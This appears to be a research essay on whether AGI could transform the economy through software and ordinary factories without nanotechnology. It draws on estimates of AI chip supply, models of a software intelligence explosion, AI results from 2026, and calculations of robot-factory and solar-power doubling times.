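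The last row of the table shows that an owner with enough information about its customers might not restrict copies at all. Real companies come closer to this by offering versions at different prices, including free ones. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's users pay, for example.

The fee also pays for development. Suppose the AI in the example costs 1,000 to develop. A sole licensor can recover that, but a developer who expects free copying from the first day would earn nothing and has no commercial reason to start. If development costs 1,500 instead, the AI is still worth building, because customers would value it at up to 2,401 above its running cost, but a licensor charging a single price could collect only 1,200.5. A purely commercial developer would wait until costs fell or demand grew. This supports Wang's concern about profit more strongly than the 49 missing copies do, because it could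 delay the whole technology.

### Free code and scarce computers

Even if the owner gave an AGI away, each copy would need something to run on. *Counting AGIs* uses this formula:

AGI population = available computing ÷ computing needed per AGI

Copying the code doesn't add computers or reduce the number each worker needs. If each worker needs one computer, a company with a million computers can run only a million workers, even if it has a billion copies of the code.

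A current estimate of the population starts with the number of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, measures this in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. It also says that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. It puts sales by the end of that year at 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 17.1 million. Total computing power then grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report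 on Epoch AI's data. That gives

12 million × 2.6 ≈ 31 million

Epoch AI allows three to six months for installation, so most of these chips should be running by December 2026.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers a hypothetical AI that could replace a remote worker and needs one H100 to run. On that assumption, the world's AI chips could run 31 million such workers. Each would work all 168 hours of the week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours. Together they would supply the hours of about 130 million full-time employees, close to the 135 million in the United States in 2024.

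That is the most the chips could do if nobody used them for anything else. Companies also need them to train new models, run experiments and choose what people see on social media. The table gives some smaller and larger cases.

| Chips and assumption | Copies running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025, one H100 per copy | 1.7 million | 7 million |
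| A fifth of all chips sold by mid-2026, one H100 per copy | 6 million | 26 million |
| All chips sold by mid-2026, one H100 per copy | 31 million | 130 million |
| Chips made in 2025–2027, today's best models (Li and Bye) | about 33–167 million | 140–700 million |
| The same chips, a cheaper model (Li and Bye) | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The last two rows come from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye used forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, to estimate how many of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here is a continuously running session of a model like the one behind Claude Code. The cheaper model is DeepSeek V4 Pro.

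One worker per H100 looks reasonable for older chips and too low for new ones. Artificial Analysis tests hardware by replaying real coding sessions and measuring how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 1.4 agents on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and 57.5 on a GB300. Epoch AI's model gives the GB300 only an eightfold advantage over the H200, and a trial running the AI model Kimi K3 reached about half the speed that Epoch's model predicted. An AGI might also need a much larger model than today's coding agents. If each copy needed ten H100s, the 31 million workers would fall to about 3 million.

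Li and Bye's two estimates differ more than tenfold for the same hardware, so the number of workers depends at least as much on the model's efficiency as on the supply of chips.

While copies of an AGI remained scarce, people would keep many jobs that it could do better. Friedman explains why with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a copy is 50 times as productive as a person in drug research and twice as productive in bookkeeping. An hour it spends on bookkeeping is worth far less than an hour it spends on research, so its owner leaves the bookkeeping to a person. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the spread of AGI through ordinary work more than it slowed the most valuable projects.

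More copies may not help those projects much either. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds that adding parallel agents lets people solve many problems faster but brings sharply diminishing returns on harder ones. If he is right, a shortage of chips would matter less for difficult research, and the extra chips that nanofactories could supply would help it less.

### When chips are scarce, the fee matters less

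If chips are scarce enough, a licence fee does not further reduce the number of copies running. Suppose, in the pricing example, that there are only enough chips for 30 copies. With or without the fee, 30 copies will run, and customers will bid the price up to 35, the price at which they want exactly 30. Waiving the fee would move money from the owner of the software to the owner of the chips without increasing the number of copies. The fee reduces that number only if there are chips for more than 49.

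The AI industry is probably close to the first situation now. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing in its rival xAI's data centres. Much of the money from such shortages goes to whoever owns the hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. For now, the supply of chips probably limits the number of AI workers more than licence fees do.

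### Delays and permanent limits

Any given number of chips is scarce only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, describes a stock on course to reach about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents has grown even faster, by 4.6 times in a year. Epoch AI expects that growth to slow, because Nvidia's next generation of chips should improve on the GB300 by about 2.2 times, compared with the eightfold jump before it.

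Matching the working hours of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 830 million copies. That is 27 times the 31 million in the estimate above, or a little under five doublings. At nine months per doubling, reaching that number would take about three and a half years.

Electricity supply might not grow fast enough. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 830 million copies would need about 930 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. The IEA expects about 90 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity for AI by the end of the decade. Renewable power plants take one to five years to complete, and transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

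But the power each copy needs is very uncertain. The same Nvidia test that put 57.5 agents on a GB300 found that a megawatt could support 61,400 agents, or about 16 watts each. At that efficiency, 830 million copies would need 14 gigawatts, which is less power than the large AI sites the IEA tracks already have. Energy could therefore delay an AGI by decades or hardly at all, depending on how much power each copy needs.

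Money would limit growth for longer. The leading developers can expand for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's example, two companies that start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than everyone else would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their computing each year only if the industry more than doubled its spending annually. The industry already spends almost 1% of world output, so seven more doublings would exceed that output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

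Licence fees should fall as competitors catch up, and developers can do without customers for as long as investors support them. A government's refusal to license a system, however, lasts until the government reverses it. The permanent limit is that every copy needs some hardware and energy. Better models and chips can reduce these needs but can't eliminate them, and nanofactories couldn't either.

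Timing weakens this case as an argument for waiting for nanotechnology. On Hall's dates, today's chip shortage will probably have eased long before nanofactories arrive. By then, software-only AGI would have run into the slower problem of how fast the rest of the economy can build power stations, chip plants and data centres, unless AGI had already found a way to build them faster.

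## The case that software alone is enough

People who think software is enough expect AI systems to take over AI research and keep discovering better algorithms. The same computers would then run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, so a shortage of chips would matter much less. Progress would accelerate without any new kind of factory, and the resulting systems could transform the world through the people and machines already in it.

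In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that this loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Part of the loop now exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

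### Sandberg's seven factors

At a 2011 workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg was struck by how confident people were about the speed of one, even though they disagreed about whether it would be fast or slow. He later asked an email list what would most limit how quickly intelligence could improve itself, and suggested seven factors. The AGI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel replied to all seven in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011).

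| Sandberg's factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | AGI projects would drive growth, whatever the rate beforehand |
| Availability of investment | Companies and governments would compete to fund a working AGI |
| Slow experiments | More and cleverer researchers would find faster ones |
| Complexity of the software | An AGI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
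| Shortage of hardware | This would slow only the early stages |
| Bandwidth | Separate AGIs could work on separate problems, and signals inside an AGI could travel much faster than those in a brain |
| Delays from the speed of light | Neurons are so slow that electronics could be 1,000 times faster before this mattered |

They assume that an AGI already exists and understands its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory. They define an explosion as a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human ability, even if it takes a century. In their example, an AGI that thought 1,000 times faster than a person could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

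Loosemore and Goertzel's reply on investment has held up best. AGI attracted little money in 2011, but they predicted that a convincing prototype would set off a national effort like the Apollo programme. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies now invest a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and Apollo did combined. Loosemore and Goertzel also expected the growth rate of the wider economy to become irrelevant. That prediction looks less reliable, because the industry can't keep doubling its budget for long unless the economy grows much faster.

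They concede that extra intelligence can't speed up every experiment, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month. But they doubt that science is near such limits. Laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, and it would be a strange coincidence if those laboratories were also already running experiments as fast as nature allows. An AGI studying how a silicon crystal grows might get the same information sooner from an ingenious micro-experiment.

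The limit on experiments could apply soon after AGI ended the shortage of researchers, even though it would be a coincidence if both limits applied today. Suppose thinking takes up 90% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes up 10%. If the thinking became 1,000 times faster and the waiting stayed the same, the whole project would be only about ten times faster. To make it 1,000 times faster, the AGI would have to speed up the experiments 1,000 times too.

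In their account, hardware matters mainly because it limits how many copies of an AGI can run. People have to train each new human expert from childhood, but a company could run a copy of an expert AGI on every suitable computer it had. If the first AGI needed a world-class supercomputer, they thought the world could build perhaps hundreds of suitable machines in a couple of years, but probably not a million. The explosion would then start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper. If an AGI can run on one H100, or even ten, the chips already sold put the world much closer to their favourable case.

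Faster hardware is also Loosemore and Goertzel's fallback. If an AGI found its own code too complex to improve, they argue, it could still run the same code on chips 1,000 times as fast. But somebody would have to invent those chips and build the plants to make them. They describe the AGI setting up a hardware laboratory, where some experiments might be slow. They add that AGI and nanotechnology could speed each other up, an idea they credit to J. Storrs Hall. A commenter in *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a forum thread about the article, objected that the AGI would first have to invent nanotechnology and micro-experiments without help from either. So if the software proves too hard to improve, their case depends on new physical technology.

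### A feedback loop with fixed hardware

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a later argument that does not depend on faster chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that AI does all AI research and that the stock of hardware stays fixed. "Software" here covers algorithms, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools or divide up its work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call this software loop the classic scenario in *Three types of intelligence explosion*.

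Eth and Davidson's simplest version begins with one AGI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AGIs on the same computer. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If the second doubling takes six papers, two AGIs need three months to write them, and if the third takes 18, four AGIs need 4.5 months. Progress would then slow even though the number of AGIs keeps growing.

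If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AGIs finish it in 1.5 months. The third doubling then takes just over a month, and each later one is shorter than the one before.

The outcome depends on whether the research needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two. Eth and Davidson capture this in a number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is above one, doubling the research more than doubles the quality of the software. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and there are twice as many researchers to do it. Therefore

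length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The slowing example corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating one to about 1.7. The table shows other values, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8-fold improvement after 7 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 32-fold improvement after 10 months |
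| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold improvement after 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | no limit, after about 9 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | no limit, after less than 3 months |

Although the mathematics implies unlimited improvement, Eth and Davidson expect r to fall below one as software approaches the most that a given computer can do. They see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability.

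Even with an r below one, better software could make up for a shortage of chips. With one H100 per worker, matching the world's working hours would take 27 times the chips sold by mid-2026. At an r of 0.7, software improvements would make the existing chips enough in under a year, with no new power stations, assuming that AI can already do all AI research and that the first doubling takes only a month. This is probably the best answer to the argument that scarce computers would hold software-only AGI back.

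### Is r above one?

Researchers can estimate r now by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a typical algorithm for large datasets became 28% more efficient each year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn that this estimate is especially shaky.

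Other estimates focus on AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured research effort by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used staff numbers at leading AI companies instead, and measured progress mainly by the fall in the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance. The less computing a model needs, the more AI researchers a chip can run.

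| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Forethought) | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |
| All AI software, with hardware growing (Forethought) | none given | 1–4 |
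| All AI software, with hardware fixed (Forethought) | none given | 0.5–2 |

Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges include values below one. Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean if they still held after AI took over the research. Software efficiency would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

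The measurements are poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection that came largely from computer vision. Researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to their work may have come from the extra chips.

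Another weakness is that most of these models treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that, in such a model, enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore sets two conditions for an explosion. AI must learn new research tasks quickly enough, and the computing it needs for tasks it can already do must fall quickly enough. The central estimates are 3.45 for the first condition and 1.07 for the second, where the threshold for each is one. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise one. The result depended most on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, which is also the input that published estimates disagree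 about most.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, checked whether self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gives

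4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. So the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also think that each point adds more than the last, in which case the average understates the effect of the newest models.

### Experiments need chips too

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research also takes computing power for experiments. Researchers usually have to train a trial model to find out whether an idea works. With a fixed number of chips, millions of AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, and the chips running them would be unavailable for those experiments.

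Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of what companies spend on AI research. If labour contributes the other third, holding computing fixed divides r by three. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.9 to 0.6, and their other estimates also fall below one.

That adjustment assumes labour can replace computing to a moderate degree. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far it can, using 27 observations of wages, staff numbers, computing and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which shows how much a company changes its mix of computing and staff when their relative price changes. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, scarce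 computing eventually stops progress however many researchers there are.

When they counted all research computing alike, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computing. When they instead assumed that only experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs matter, the estimate was −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. With any elasticity below one, their model allows an explosion only if a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced one, which they find implausible.

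The disagreement is about whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. Sometimes they are. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The data can't resolve the disagreement, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, every year. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024.

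Work published in 2026 has not resolved this. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, but it describes how well AI's work can replace human work on other research tasks, and the model leaves out computing for experiments.

Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers how fast research could go with unlimited labour. Let K be computing and L be labour, both equal to 1 today:

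pace of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
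| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research, and has doubts about one below 30. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent options. He also notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years earlier, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it comes from a period when total computing power was growing quickly.

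Even with a ceiling of 32, a year's progress could take less than two weeks, until new ideas became too hard to find. Davidson puts the chance of a very large explosion at 10–40%, meaning that software improvements would match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing in less than a year, with no new hardware. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

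Training time could also be a bottleneck, because a large model can take three months or more to train. But companies can improve a model after its main training, or use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In an example from Forethought, a 30-fold gain in efficiency would let a company train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

### What AI had achieved by late 2026

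By late 2026, AI running on ordinary computers had solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026).

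An internal Anthropic model overturned two standard assumptions in computer science about how hard certain problems are. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the work must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof, bringing the exponent down from 2 to 1.9992. This is important in theory, but it would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

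The National Security Agency supplied unexplained "seed" numbers for elliptic-curve cryptography standards that are widely used in the United States, and some people suspected a backdoor. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

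AI also completed very large programming projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) described how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reported that one engineer did most of this with AI, backed by a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

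Claude has also written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares this with the 20 person-years that experts spent verifying one operating-system kernel.

### Success where computers can check the answer

People could check all of these achievements without a laboratory. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. Valsorda could run the random number generator and compare the seeds. Programmers can run a translated program through the tests that the original passed. People also find mistakes quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after a day because of a sign error.

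Quick checking also helps models gain the ability in the first place. Chan and colleagues explain that in mathematics and programming, developers can train a model on its own attempts by rewarding the ones that succeed. In biology, progress may depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect acceleration to come first in areas such as software, games and mathematics, and progress to stay slow in messier work.

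The pattern may look stronger than it is, because people confirm the easily checked successes first. If an AI had found a better way to run a hospital in 2026, nobody would be sure of it for years.

The clearest contrast comes from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (October 2026) that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided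 the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times (September 2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

The search took less than a day because the DNA sequences were already in a database. To learn what the enzymes do, biologists have to make and test them, and weeks later they still had no answer. One case can't show how much AI will speed up biology overall, but it illustrates how a quick discovery on a computer can still require slow laboratory work.

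Much of AI research consists of changing a program and measuring the result, which makes it closer to mathematics than to biology. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen in AI research while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Software alone may well be enough to produce extremely capable AI, but whether it is also enough to transform daily life and production depends on how well the AI's abilities carry over to work that a computer can't check.

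Chan and colleagues list large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. On that view, AGI would become transformative before nanofactories existed, and nanofactories would be one of its results.

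## The case that ordinary robots and factories would do most of the work

Some people agree with Hall that AGI would need new machinery to transform production, but think the machinery could be of an ordinary kind. If AI could control robots as well as skilled people use their hands, robots could staff the factories that make robots, and the workforce would grow along with everything else. These factories would still cast aluminium and cut steel, though nanotechnology might improve them later.

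Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar model this process in *The industrial explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually the machines shrink to molecular scale. They expect this process to start after an intelligence explosion and go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

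### AI-directed human labour

At first there would be few capable robots, so AI would try to get more out of human workers. They could wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch them work and advise them moment by moment. The AI could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

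They round this to ten. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, and studies of firms suggest the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The last factor assumes that people who lose desk jobs to AI take up physical work.

All three factors look too high. A firm may be productive partly because it hired good workers, so the first two overlap. Doubling the number of workers without adding machines wouldn't double output. If labour has an exponent of two-thirds, as in the textbook production function, output would rise by only 59%.

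Firms also differ for reasons that better management can't remove. Damon Binder reports in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026) that an American plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread in productivity comes from management, research, computing and education, and the rest reflects things like pricing, location and measurement error. On those figures, the second factor would be about 1.17 instead of 3, and the total gain would be a little under fourfold. A gain that large within a few years would still be extraordinary, but it could happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

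### Robot factories that double in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots can do every physical job, including making more robots, their number would double about once a year. Two calculations in an appendix support this estimate.

One calculation treats American manufacturing as a machine for making more factories. In 2022 it added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so

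doubling time ≈ 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years

Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times faster, reducing the time to a year or less. The calculation is weak because it counts dollars, and much of the $2.6 trillion is food, medicine and other goods that can't produce anything. The figure also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to double as well.

The other calculation starts with a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it would also be twice as productive as an average worker, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because building new factories is slow and costs more when rushed. Then they shorten it to about a year because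 AI would take over the design and office work included in a robot's price.

They rightly give this method less weight, because a wage shows what a robot could earn while workers are scarce, and that wage would fall once robots were plentiful. The end of the appendix suggests that the first doublings would take a few years, longer than the one year given in the main text.

### What the input-output tables show

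Binder reaches a similar figure by a more reliable method. He starts with the US government's 2017 tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment each one holds. In his model, robots and chips replace the workers. He then uses John von Neumann's method to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, with factories running at emergency levels, he gets a growth rate of 0.788 a year:

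doubling time = 0.693 ÷ 0.788 = 0.88 years

That is between ten and eleven months, or about 13 months including the time to put up buildings and install equipment.

The cost of the robots has little effect on growth. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does $260,000 of work a year, which pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, and factories ran no more intensively than today, the economy would still double in just over two years. Poorer metal ores would slow growth only slightly. Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil, and the economy would have to switch to electricity.

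Binder's result is the strongest evidence against the claim that AGI needs molecular manufacturing. Hall expected nanotechnology to make the economy double every 12 to 16 months, and Binder estimates about the same rate with the factories of 2017.

Binder estimates that changing production methods would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months. Robots don't need offices, and machines built to last 30 years are wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods would also become economical again. Steel mills in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton of steel than mills do now, which saves money when labour is nearly free.

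An engineer who commented on the article got five weeks from a cruder calculation, mainly by assuming machines five times smaller, which would run most processes about five times faster. This applies Hall's argument about small parts to machines still large enough for a person to pick up.

Today's economy could not grow at these rates at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder calculates that if AGI arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

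One reader of Binder's series thought that advanced chip plants would be the bottleneck because they are so complex and take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but said he had not studied the question in detail. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. A third gave the best answer, which was that rival owners could put the output into an arms race, which has no natural end.

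A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables show how fast machinery could copy itself if AI could already do all the work and the owners chose to reinvest. They can't show whether either condition will hold.

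### From one year to a few days

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as manufacturers gain experience and costs fall. If robots become half as expensive to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Across the economy as a whole, costs fall by half after production has doubled about three times. For most of the industries they list, it takes between one and ten doublings, and they guess one to five for robots.

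They then estimate how far this could go. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there would be enough energy for 10¹⁴ of them. That is about a billion times the number of humanoid robots that had ever existed when they wrote, so reaching it would take about 30 doublings. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes one year.

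| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for 30 doublings | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10 years | 6 days |
| 3 | 6 years | 9 hours |
| 1 | 2 years | 0.03 seconds |

The learning curve must stop somewhere, since no factory will produce a second set of robots in 0.03 seconds, but this method can't determine where. Davidson and Hadshar also note that factories or mines might improve more slowly than robots and slow the whole process. The energy figure is optimistic too, since Binder expects a working robot to use about a kilowatt.

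Their other argument comes from biology. Some bacteria double within hours but are too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and a population of them can double in days in ideal conditions. Davidson and Hadshar take this as proof that fairly complex things can copy themselves that fast, and conclude that an industrial explosion might eventually reach doubling times of days or weeks.

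Davidson and Hadshar concede that flies may be too weak and simple to be a good guide. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence because people can always argue about which animal to choose. Flies also eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't have to smelt metal or make chips. Flies grow using molecular machinery, so their speed, if it is evidence at all, supports nanotechnology rather than steel robots. This probably explains why Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last. They argue that engineers would keep shrinking the machines because smaller things are quicker to build, partly because having more surface for their weight lets them take in material faster.

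### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Binder tried to estimate how fast ordinary technology could grow, without relying on evidence from animals. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* designs a power system from its components up, assuming that robot labour is abundant. Epoch AI knows of no other public study that works out how fast an economy with AI labour could build a particular technology.

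Binder chose energy because that sector takes longer than any other to recoup what goes into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth each day, even if nothing else limits its growth. Today's silicon panels need about a year, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades.

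Binder's panel only has to last one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night:

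4,080,000 joules ÷ 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days

A usable system also needs cables, converters, batteries for the night and power lines. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. With these and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the payback time rises to 10.4 days.

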